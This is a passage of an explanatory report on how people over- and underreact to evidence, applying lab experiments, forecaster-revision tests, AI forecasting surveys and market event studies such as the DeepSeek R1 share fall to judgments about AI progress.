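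In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. The best strategy is to start predicting blue as soon as a switch is more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy condition, subjects started predicting blue when the true probability of a switch was only 11% on average. In the most unstable and precise condition, they waited until it was 90%. They also changed their predictions 42% more often than the best strategy required, so this time they overreacted overall.

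Massey and Wu suggest that people can make small, cautious adjustments when they state a probability, but not when they must choose a colour. The same person could therefore underreact when asked for a probability and overreact when asked for a decision. This matters for AI developers, who must eventually either release a model or withhold it.

### Where overreaction turns into underreaction

For decades, most experiments found that people underreacted to evidence, but most of them used fairly strong signals. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found no likelihood ratio below 1.5 in a survey of 21 papers on signals of this kind. They therefore tested 16 signal strengths, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02, which is almost uninformative, to about 20.

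Their 500 online subjects knew that a computer had chosen a green or a purple deck, each with probability 50%, and how many diamonds and spades each deck contained. Subjects saw one card from the chosen deck and stated the probability that each deck was the chosen one. For example, if 60% of the green deck's cards were diamonds and 60% of the purple deck's were spades, drawing a diamond made the green deck 60% likely.

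Subjects overreacted when the correct answer was below 60% and underreacted when it was above about 67%. Augenblick and colleagues put the turning point at 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. They fitted the average response with the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By this formula, a card that should lead to an answer of 55% leads to about 56%. A card that justifies 80% leads to about 76%, and one that justifies 95% to about 88%. The overreaction looks tiny in percentage points, but subjects treated the weakest cards as if they were about twice as strong as they really were.

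The explanation is that people usually know which direction a signal should move their beliefs, but not how far. Unsure of its true strength, they treat it as closer to average than it is, so they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Subjects who scored worse on a short test of careful reasoning made larger errors in both directions, as the theory predicts. When a card carried no information, 69 of the 72 people who saw it answered 50%, so subjects were not simply reluctant to give that answer.

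The same misjudgement affected what subjects bought in another part of the experiment, where they could pay for up to three cards before guessing the deck. When a card was too weak to be worth its price, most still bought at least one. When the cards were strong enough to justify buying all three, 81% bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases, but it doesn't explain why subjects bought too few strong cards. An AI developer with the same habits would run too many cheap, uninformative tests and too few good ones.

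People also undervalue repetition. Subjects gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card that justified the same conclusion. They always saw the single cards first, so fatigue or learning could explain some of the difference, but the result is consistent with the earlier finding that people neglect sample size.

### Complicated questions and surprising answers

The card experiments offer only two possibilities, but a question about AI may have many. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas argue that people simplify a complex question by focusing on the possibilities that stand out, then judge even those imprecisely. They predict more overreaction when the situation is complex, the signal is noisy or the news is surprising, and underreaction when the situation is simple, the signal is precise and the news is expected. They report that a series of preregistered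 experiments supports these predictions.

Simplification can cause overreaction. Suppose a model is equally likely to be at any of four levels of hacking ability, and a test flags 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of models at those levels, from lowest to highest. A flag should raise the probability of the highest level from 25% to 40%. But a flag brings the most dangerous levels to mind, and someone who thinks only about the top two would put that probability at 57%.

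People can't make this mistake when they have only two levels to consider. Developers often reduce a range of abilities to a single question, whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, so they may underreact to a precise test. A newspaper reader who imagines everything a flagged model might do could overreact to the same test.

Bastianello and Imas argue in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* that people who neglect a single feature of a signal overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in the card experiment, but that this pattern can break down when people neglect several features at once. The only feature that matters for a card is the mix of suits in the decks, while an AI test has many, including the number of tasks, the quality of elicitation and whether the model cheated. The experiments are therefore more reliable for predicting how people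 will misjudge simple tests than how they will misjudge an evaluation like METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When nobody knows how reliable the signal is

Augenblick and colleagues also showed subjects a card without telling them which of two strengths it had. In one version, the card justified an answer of either 50.5% or 80.7%, with equal probability, so the correct answer was the average, 65.6%. Subjects answered 62.0% on average. In a second version, the weaker possibility pointed slightly towards the other deck, and the average answer was 60.9%, although the correct answer was the same. Subjects seem to have judged each possible strength separately and then combined the two judgments, instead of averaging the strengths first. This evidence is weak because the paper reports standard errors of more than 5 percentage points, which is larger than the shortfall in either version.

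Yucheng Liang's *Learning from Unknown Information Sources* also found that people react less to a source whose accuracy is uncertain than to an equivalent source of known, medium accuracy. This gap was larger for good news than for bad. If people judge AI tests in the same way, they will underreact more to reassuring results than to alarming ones when a test's accuracy is uncertain.

In both experiments, subjects could at least work out an average. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, study the harder case in which a signal has several possible interpretations and people may not be willing to average them. An observer cannot see which interpretation someone has in mind, so they designed an experiment to infer people's attitude to this uncertainty from their behaviour. The attitude matters for AI because confusing evidence can leave people less sure of their beliefs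 than before, in which case more tests may not settle a disagreement.

### What the experiments predict for AI tests

In the earlier example, a flag from a test with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise a developer's estimate from 10% to 31%. According to the formula from the card experiment, people would treat that ratio as about 3.1 and raise the estimate to only 26%. If everyone trusts the test, the likely error is a mild underreaction.

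The prediction changes if the test is ambiguous. If there is an even chance that it flags models at random, the correct estimate is only 17%. Someone who notices the flag but forgets the doubts about the test will still estimate between 26% and 31%, a clear overreaction. But the experiments on uncertain signals suggest that someone just reminded of those doubts will estimate less than 17%.

How people react to the same ambiguous AI test may therefore depend on how they hear about it. People who read only a headline see the result without the doubts, so they should tend to overreact, while evaluators who have spent weeks arguing about whether the test works should tend to underreact. No experiment has made this comparison with AI evidence, but one would be easy to run.

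The experiments predict that people will underreact to a long run of consistent tests. Suppose five independent tests each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and all flag the model. Together they have a ratio of 32, which should raise the probability from 10% to 78%. By the same formula, someone who judges all five results at once will treat the combined ratio as about 9.6 and estimate 52%. Someone who revises their estimate after each test will reach about 76%, because people judge evidence with a ratio of 2 almost correctly. A simple remedy is to write down a new estimate after each result.

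The remedy could backfire with very weak signals. If ten independent anecdotes each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, they should raise a 10% estimate to 22%. Someone who overreacts slightly to each will reach about 33%.

AI tests may share flaws, such as the same poor method of drawing out what a model can do. Someone who gives a long run of test results less weight for that reason is not underreacting. An outside observer would need to know how closely the tests' errors are related before judging the response too small.

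System neglect gives a less definite prediction, because AI's rapid change is a reason to expect underreaction, while its often noisy tests are a reason to expect overreaction. In the table above, subjects in an unstable environment with noisy signals said 19% when the correct answer was 27%, so on balance they underreacted. But the speed of change and the signal quality in that experiment were not based on measurements of AI.

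### Would developers and officials make the same mistakes?

AI developers are almost never told exactly how reliable their evidence is, as laboratory subjects are. In the published version of their paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tried a more natural task. They asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win, then asked again after a new event such as a successful shot. The fans received no numerical likelihoods, and the researchers compared their answers with an independent statistical estimate. The fans overreacted in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted in the fourth, when a basket can decide the game. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came in the third quarter.

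AI developers, however, get much less feedback than basketball fans, who have watched many games end. Practice helped subjects in the card experiment, who overweighted weak signals less with every round. In Massey and Wu's first experiment, subjects learned at the end of each sequence whether a switch had happened, but nearly all the improvement came in the first quarter of the session, and system neglect never disappeared. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found large improvements in some of 12 environments and almost none in others, depending partly on how consistent the feedback was. A developer may never find out whether a flagged model had crossed a threshold, so experience with AI tests is unlikely to correct these errors quickly.

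Laboratory stakes are low as well. In the card experiment, subjects received $3 for taking part, and only five, chosen at random, received a bonus of $10 or $100. People might think harder if a mistake could cost a company billions. To test this, Augenblick and colleagues examined more than 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. They used the principle that a rational forecaster's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as uncertainty falls. Prices moved too much when the outcome was a long time away and news about it was weak. In the last two weeks before an options contract expired, prices no longer moved too much, or moved too little.

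The pattern evidently persists when money is at stake. Prices are an imperfect measure of belief, though, because they also reflect investors' attitudes to risk. Options traders can also learn from contracts that expire all the time, whereas no AI company has decided many times whether to withhold a dangerous model.

Most laboratory subjects also decide alone, whereas AI companies use committees. Averaging the members' judgments can cancel out mistakes that point in different directions, but not a mistake that most members share. If all of them treat a strong signal as an average one, so will the committee. Having one member check the reliability of each test might help more than adding opinions, since system neglect comes from overlooking reliability, but none of the experiments described here tested this.

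Expertise may not help people weigh evidence if it also makes them overconfident. In a preregistered experiment, Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found that overestimating the accuracy of their own beliefs made subjects revise those beliefs less. Higher costs of information also made subjects less responsive. An AI researcher who feels sure what a model can do, and who would need weeks to run a better test, could respond less to new evidence for both reasons.

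A few researchers have run experiments on officials, using evidence about public programmes instead of coloured balls. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news, and too little weight to the width of a study's confidence interval. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues found that municipal officials were willing to pay for research findings and changed their beliefs when they learned them. Mayors who heard about research on reminder letters to taxpayers were more likely to introduce the letters.

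The Brazilian results are encouraging, but a reminder letter is cheap, meets little opposition and is easy to stop, none of which is true of restricting an AI model. Vivalt and Coville's result may be more relevant to AI, since so many AI measurements have wide margins of error. An official who made the same mistake with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would remember the 12-hour figure and forget the very wide interval around it.

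## How experts and forecasters have revised their AI forecasts

Outside laboratory experiments, nobody knows exactly how much a piece of AI news should change a forecast, so researchers can't check a single revision against a correct answer. But forecasters leave a record of dated estimates, and economists have two statistical tests that can detect overreaction or underreaction in such a record even when the strength of each piece of news is unknown.

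### Whether revisions predict errors

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed comparing each revision of a forecast with the error that remained afterwards. Their test fits a line through many past forecasts:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

The left side is the error in the new forecast, and the bracket on the right is the revision. If forecasters use news correctly, b is zero, because the revision should not help predict the error. If b is positive, outcomes tend to be above forecasts that people have just raised and below forecasts that they have just lowered, which means that forecasters are underreacting to news. A negative b means that they are overreacting. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a b of 1.2 for the average forecast of US inflation. When forecasters had raised their average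 by 1 percentage point, inflation was typically another 1.2 points above the new average, so they should have raised it by 2.2 points.

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) applied the test to individual forecasters as well as to the average forecast, and for individuals they mostly found the opposite sign. They used 22 series of quarterly forecasts of American growth, inflation, interest rates and other variables, from two surveys of about 40 forecasters each. The slope was positive for the average forecast in 17 series but negative for individuals in 14. For nominal GDP, it was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

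Both results can be true because forecasters see different news. Suppose four events will affect growth, which will change by the sum of their effects, and each of four forecasters learns of a different one. One forecaster learns of an event worth +0.5 points and overreacts, raising her forecast by 0.75. The other three events are as likely to be bad as good, so on average growth will end up 0.25 points below her new forecast. But if all four events happen to be worth +0.5 and every forecaster reacts as she did, growth rises by 2 points while the average forecast rises by only 0.75. The average forecast underreacts, even though each forecaster overreacted to her own news, because none of them knew about the other three events.

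Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters overreact to news by about 50%, but individuals underreacted when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates. Careless answers could also look like overreaction, because a forecast that is too high by accident produces both a large upward revision and an outcome below the forecast. The researchers checked for this by comparing revisions at one forecast horizon with errors at another, and the overreaction remained.

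Most published records of AI forecasts give only a group's median. Even if that median moves too slowly, individual forecasters may be overreacting to the news they each follow.

### Whether beliefs move more than uncertainty falls

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) sets out the other test, which applies to probabilities and is behind the betting-market and options results described earlier. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when someone is certain. On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the fall in their uncertainty. More movement than that suggests that someone overreacts to news or forgets earlier evidence, and less suggests underreaction.

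Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model this year. She revises this to 70%, then 40%, then 60%, and finally to 100% when the company releases the model.

movement = 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.33

fall in uncertainty = 0.5 × 0.5 − 1 × 0 = 0.25

She moved 32% more than her uncertainty fell, but this doesn't prove she was irrational, because a rational forecaster's movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. For example, a rational person waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands heads, he rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.31. If it lands tails, he drops to 0%, for a movement of 0.06. The average is 0.19, which equals his initial uncertainty, although neither path has that movement.

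In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin calculated that a single path starting at 50% would need a movement of about 2.07 to reject rational updating with 95% confidence. The forecaster above moved far less than that. A single path cannot prove underreaction, since a rational person may happen to learn in very small steps. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% contributes 0.25 on average by the time it resolves, so a tester would need about 12 such questions, or about 33 that start at 10%.

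Augenblick and Rabin had much more data on geopolitics, where more than 3,000 forecasters made predictions about nearly 300 events between 2011 and 2014. These forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those who revised their beliefs too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting exchange showed no such excess once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

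The test doesn't work on dates alone, and many AI forecasts are stated as a median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, a year has no fixed scale, so even large swings could be rational for a forecaster who is uncertain enough. Testing the revisions would also require knowing how uncertain the forecaster was each time, and few AI forecasts include that information.

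### What happened to the forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, has one of the few sets of AI forecasts old enough to compare with outcomes. In 2022, it ran a tournament in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the 38 outcomes known so far. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened.

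| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advance in language models probably lies behind all four results. If so, and they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a ratio of only about 4, which is the gap between the two groups on the Olympiad question. If the four results were independent, the ratio would be about 65, since the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters'.

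The sample may also exaggerate how wrong the forecasters were. A question about when AI will win a gold medal resolves early only if AI wins early, so the first questions of this kind to resolve will tend to be those where AI progressed faster than cautious forecasters expected. The three benchmark questions do not have this bias.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their errors on AI. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters didn't beat a simple extrapolation of the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still didn't clearly beat that extrapolation.

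These results don't directly show how forecasters revised their views. A forecast from 2022 can turn out too low because the forecaster underreacted to visible signs of progress, or because progress sped up in a way nobody could have foreseen. To distinguish the two, researchers would need several forecasts from the same people before each outcome. The results also don't show who is right about catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

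### Why sceptics and worriers hardly moved

The tournament had revealed a very large disagreement about AI risk, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. They exchanged arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other. According to the institute's summary, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

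The researchers doubted that misunderstanding or lack of effort explained the disagreement. The two groups expected fairly similar things by 2030 and disagreed mainly about the longer term, including how quickly AI would become powerful and how well society would respond. One of the best questions the researchers found for narrowing the 20-point gap between the groups was whether, before 2030, independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

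This can happen without stubbornness if both groups follow Bayes' rule. Suppose they both accept a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4. The concerned group should go from 20% to 50%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to about 0.5%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to nearly 50, even though both have updated correctly. To reach 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, equivalent to almost four independent flags from the earlier examples' test with a ratio of 4. A small change in percentage points is therefore poor evidence of underreaction when someone starts from a very low probability.

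Familiar arguments should not change anyone's mind much either, and people recruited for their strong views on AI risk had probably heard most of the arguments before. The best argument that participants updated too little is that the disagreement was itself evidence. If a well-informed person has read the same material and their estimate differs from yours by a factor of more than 100, you have some reason to doubt your own. How much depends on whether you think they judge these questions as well as you do, which the study could not measure. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the work as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

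A better way to study revisions is to ask people in advance how a result would change their forecasts. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, who predicted the pace and effects of AI progress under several hypothetical test results. If one of those results occurs, researchers can compare each person's new forecast with the one they gave in the survey. Eighteen people are too few to establish a general tendency, but a larger survey would remove much of the guesswork about how much weight each forecaster gives a result.

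### What the 2026 panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The institute asked respondents how long the best model's time horizon would be by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80% instead of METR's usual 50%.

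The record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the record had risen by most of the amount that the median expert expected over more than eight months.

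The panel's median forecast, that the record would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR had measured the same pace for the 50% horizon from 2019 to early 2025. More recent progress had been faster. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, was using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which would have taken the record to about 6 hours by December. The median forecast gave the long-run trend much more weight than the recent one, which could be underreaction or reasonable doubt about a short and noisy series. One early success for the faster view should count for less than it seems to, because a record can pass a forecast months early, while a shortfall can't be confirmed until the deadline.

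The longer-range answers are harder to reconcile with the trend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, as it did earlier, a model would get from 3.1 hours to 8 by early 2027. The experts' two answers together imply that the doubling time will lengthen to almost three years after 2026. That could happen, for instance, if developers run short of computing power or money. Some experts may also have doubted that METR could measure an 8-hour horizon, given how few long tasks it had.

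The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' two answers together imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

The experts were very uncertain, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation is about 19 years. Augenblick and Rabin show that the squared movements in a forecast of a date should on average add up to the fall in its variance, or about 370 squared years here by the time everyone knows the answer. A two-year revision contributes 4. A rational forecaster with this much uncertainty would therefore make many such revisions, though news reports often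 treat them as important.

The panel's most useful result on revisions comes from asking panelists twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individuals moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their estimates by more than a point and 11% lowering them by as much. As in the economic surveys, people were evidently seeing different news or interpreting the same news differently.

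### Why AGI dates have moved in different directions

Other groups have published AGI dates for longer, and their revisions do not agree. The research group AI Impacts asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has separate questions for a weak and a strong version of AGI. The AI Futures Project focuses on when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

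| Forecasts | Period | Revision | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 to 2022 | From 2061 to 2060 | Respondents |
| AI Impacts | 2022 to 2023 | From 2060 to 2047 | Respondents, with more conferences included |
| AI Futures | April to December 2025 | Later | The forecasting model |
| AI Futures | December 2025 to August 2026 | Earlier | The evidence and parts of the model |
| Metaculus | August 2025 to July 2026 | Later | Participants and time left |
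| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | Greater impact by 2040 | Nothing in the question or the matched group |

The AI Impacts record looks most like underreaction. Between 2016 and 2022, language models went from producing barely coherent text to writing working code, but the forecast date moved by only one year. It moved by 13 years in the next survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. If researchers had been responding to progress as it happened, some of that change should have come earlier. Alternatively, they may have responded correctly until 2022 and then overreacted to a popular product. The regression test can't distinguish between these explanations without a known outcome.

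Question wording can change a forecast by more than either revision did. AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do every occupation, which should be much the same as doing every task. In 2023, the combined answer for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Respondents who answer similar questions so differently do not have a precise date in mind, and a small change in phrasing could easily be mistaken for a change of view.

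The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with wording too. Its June post defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, but a footnote describes AI that outperforms the best humans at most non-physical tasks. An earlier question about three scenarios for 2030 asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each one. The institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, then corrected the description after readers objected.

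A survey's median forecast can also move because different people answered, even if no one changed their mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. When experts disagree this much, replacing some of them can move the median as much as new evidence can. This weakens conclusions from AI Impacts and Metaculus, whose participants change, but not from the Forecasting Research Institute's matched group.

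The change in Metaculus forecasts is the most puzzling, because the dates got later while measured capability rose. By July 2026, the median date for the strong version of AGI was October 2032. A median can move later simply because time passes without AGI. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years from the start of 2026, which puts the median at the start of 2031. If 2026 passes without AGI, nine years remain and the median moves to the middle of 2031, even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI has not arrived yet. At the start of 2026, the expected revision was still zero, because there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive that year, about four and a half years before the median. A shift of a few months in a year could therefore be rational.

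The resolution criteria could explain more of the delay, because they involve factors that time horizons don't measure. The strong version requires a system that can pass tests of knowledge, programming and conversation and also assemble a complicated model car. A forecaster who thinks software is advancing quickly but robotics is not could reasonably move the date later. Even the weak version requires one system to pass a particular kind of Turing test and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A company may have no interest in running these old tests, so the date depends partly on when someone chooses to run them.

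The same few named people make the AI Futures Project's forecasts, so changing participants are not a problem, but their method keeps changing. Their December 2025 model gave a later date for the automated coder, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The April 2026 update moved the date earlier, partly because time horizons had been growing faster. By August, the forecasters' timelines were "slightly shorter" again, and they said that better modelling and evidence had made them more confident. The shift later and then earlier might reflect overreaction, or it might equally come from fixing mistakes in the model, and three revisions are far too few to tell which.

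### The slowdown that many people saw in 2025

In 2025, some forecasters and many commentators came to believe that AI progress had slowed. The belief spread after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and many found the new model only a little better than earlier models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, saw the release as further proof that making language models larger would not lead to AGI.

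The measurements available at the time did not show a slowdown. METR's 50% time horizon was about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, released less than four months later. This implies a doubling time of six to seven months, roughly the pace of the previous six years. The gold-level Olympiad result, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely, came a few weeks before GPT-5. In January 2026, METR estimated from a larger set of tasks that the doubling time since 2024 had been about three months, although wide error margins for the newest models make the exact figure doubtful.

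A disappointing product launch is a weak signal about the rate of progress. OpenAI had released several improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users compared GPT-5 with a model a few months old instead of one more than two years old. Frequent releases should produce smaller steps whether or not progress is slowing. If a launch like this had an 80% chance of disappointing people under a slowdown and a 50% chance otherwise, someone who thought a slowdown was 20% likely should have raised that estimate to about 29%. People who became convinced of a slowdown because of the launch overreacted, as laboratory subjects tend to do with weak signals.

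Some sceptics had better evidence. In July 2025, METR reported that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. This was a good reason to doubt how useful AI was at the time, but a single measurement could not show whether the models were improving more slowly. Progress also fell behind some of the boldest predictions, including parts of *AI 2027*. Forecasters who had expected faster progress were right to move their dates later, but missing those forecasts did not mean that progress had slowed.

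### Which forecasts are long enough to test

The strongest evidence that forecasters underreact comes from group forecasts of AI test results over one to three years. The tournament forecasts from 2022 were too low, and AI results had almost passed the panel's end-of-2026 forecast before its survey closed. AISI's repeated upward revisions of its hacking forecasts fit the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A simple trend line would have helped in several of these cases. But a single unexpected acceleration in language models could explain all of these underestimates, and none of the cases formally tests how revisions relate to later errors.

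Forecasts of AGI dates don't provide comparable evidence. There are no outcomes to check them against, most come without a measure of uncertainty, and the published revisions point in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's matched group has the best design, but so far it has revised its forecast only once, on a question about 2040. The adversarial collaboration, in which 22 participants answered questions about 2100, can show why people disagree about AI risk but not which of them reacted wrongly.

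Questions that resolve within a year would produce a usable record fastest, provided that the same people revise their answers several times before each outcome. The panel's surveys have begun to include more of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model and included questions about cybercrime losses and catastrophes. If panelists gave monthly probabilities on a dozen such questions, each starting near 50%, the second test would have just enough data to detect a large error. Detecting an excess of 20%, like the one among geopolitical forecasters, would require many more questions, covering developments that do not all depend on the next big model.

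## What market prices show about investors' reactions

Investors trade on AI news every day, so financial markets produce a much longer record of reactions to it than surveys of forecasters do. The record is harder to interpret, however, because a share price isn't a probability and reflects only the consequences for shareholders.

### How an event study works

To measure the effect of a piece of news on a share, economists estimate what the share would have done without it. They begin with the share's beta, which is how far it typically moves, in percent, when the whole market moves by 1%. The abnormal return is what remains after they subtract the expected move:

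abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's beta and α is its average return on days when the market doesn't move, which is usually close to zero. Suppose a share with a beta of 1.5 falls 17% on a day when the market falls 2%. The market's move explains a fall of 3%, so the abnormal return is about −14%. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period that the news could not have affected. *The Price of Permission* (2026), an event study, used the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

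Later returns could show whether investors misjudged the news. If investors overreact, abnormal returns should later tend to reverse as they correct their mistake, whereas if they underreact, the share price should keep drifting in the original direction. The test that compares forecasters' revisions with their later errors uses the same logic.

One event can't establish that investors overreacted or underreacted, because shares also move for unrelated reasons. Suppose a share's abnormal return on an ordinary day has a standard deviation of 2.5%. A return of −14% is more than five times that, so it clearly wasn't an ordinary movement. But over the next 20 trading days, ordinary movements add up to a standard deviation of about 11%, so a rebound that recovers half the loss could easily be chance. If overreaction typically caused a 3% rebound over 20 days, a researcher would need more than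 50 independent events to detect it. Waiting longer makes the problem worse, since the standard deviation grows to about 40% over a year.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests at a surprisingly low cost. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts the price of R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. Training its base model reportedly cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. If developers could build frontier models so cheaply, they might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

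Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than twice the previous one-day record, according to The Edge Singapore. The dollar record mostly reflects Nvidia's size, but the percentage fall was also the company's largest since March 2020. The S&P 500 index fell 1.5%, so if Nvidia's beta was 1.5, its abnormal return was about −15%.

Four full trading days passed between the release and the fall. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that public attention peaked only on 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. Investors may have underreacted for a week and then followed the crowd. But it was also reasonable to wait for outsiders to examine the model, because most of DeepSeek's efficiency claims were self-reported. The app's popularity was no reason to believe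 the claimed training cost, since people download a free app without knowing what it cost to build.

Investors distinguished between companies. Taboga compares the episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, another Chinese model that was close to the frontier but priced much like its American rivals.

| Share or index | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
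| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | – | −35.1% |

The overall market fell equally in both cases, but the heaviest losses were among companies that sell computing power after R1, and among Chinese developers that sell similar models after Kimi K3. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% in abnormal returns around the DeepSeek release, relative to companies with little exposure. That makes sense if cheap models are bad for chipmakers and good for their customers. Taboga treats his figures as descriptive only, because both periods were during earnings seasons and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between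 the United States and Iran.

The fear about chip demand turned out to be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. By January 2026, Nvidia's shares had risen 58% since the sell-off, which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called a "massive overreaction" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

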